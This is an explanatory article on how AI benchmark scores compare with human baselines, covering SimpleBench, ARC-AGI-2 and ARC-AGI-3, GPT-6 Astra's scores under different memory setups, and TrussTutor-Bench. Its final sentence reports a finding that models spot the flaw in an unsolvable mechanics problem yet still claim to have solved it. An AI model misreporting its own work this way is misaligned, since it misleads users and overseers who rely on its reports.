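When SimpleBench was new in 2024, the best model, o1-preview, scored 41.7%. By November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro Preview had reached 76.4%, according to the leaderboard on SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models*. Claude Fable 5 took the lead in June 2026 with 81.9%, according to Mikhail Doroshenko's newsletter. On 8 September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 stood at 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5%, according to *SimpleBench* (2026), a page from the browser company Tabbit. Both scores are above the human average of 83.7%.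 Only ten of the questions are public, so the models are unlikely to have learned the answers from the internet.

The human average comes from only 225 answers, 25 from each of nine people, so its margin of error is at least about five points. The lead of nearly three points therefore shows that the large gap of 2024 has closed, but not that the models are better than people. The highest human score Tabbit gives is 95.4%, which no model had reached.

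People missed about one in six of these questions even though they can reason about time and space, so the same score doesn't show that a model can't. A more specific prompt improved the scores of some early models only slightly, which suggests that they didn't fail simply because they hadn't been warned about trick questions.

Human baselines can also make a test look easier than it is, because an item that someone can solve isn't necessarily one that most people find simple. *ARC-AGI-2*, a set of abstract visual puzzles, had a listed human score of 100%, but *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* argues that the benchmark's technical paper implies about 53%. Its successor, ARC-AGI-3, consists of games whose goals players must discover. In ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the results for one game appear to show that only two of twelve people completed every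 level.

### The same model under different conditions

Leading models scored below 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, according to BestHub's *Humans Achieve 100% While Top AI Models Score Below 0.4% on ARC‑AGI‑3*. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup, which carries forward only the notes the model saves, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It scored 99.9%, at a lower effort setting, when it also kept its earlier reasoning from one step to the next. OpenAI reports that it was more efficient than the human baseline on 96% of the levels.

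A tester who used only the standard arrangement might have concluded that GPT-6 Astra lacked some of the reasoning these games require. The second result shows that the model could do nearly all of that reasoning when it didn't have to reconstruct its earlier thinking. The lower score is still useful, because a company that deploys the model without this kind of memory should expect results closer to it.

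*TrussTutor-Bench* (October 2026) tests 13 models on the forces in trusses, the frameworks of straight bars that support many bridges and roofs. Ten of the models did better on textbook problems than on new ones, but the median difference was only 1.8 points, so recall of published problems apparently made little difference. This doesn't conflict with the results on unpuzzles, because the new truss problems were not near-copies of famous ones with a different answer.

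The models also had to judge students' work, for instance by confirming a correct solution that the student insisted was wrong. The models that solved problems best weren't necessarily the most reliable judges. *TrussTutor-Bench* cites a related finding that models can identify the flaw in a mechanics problem that has no solution and still report that they have solved it.
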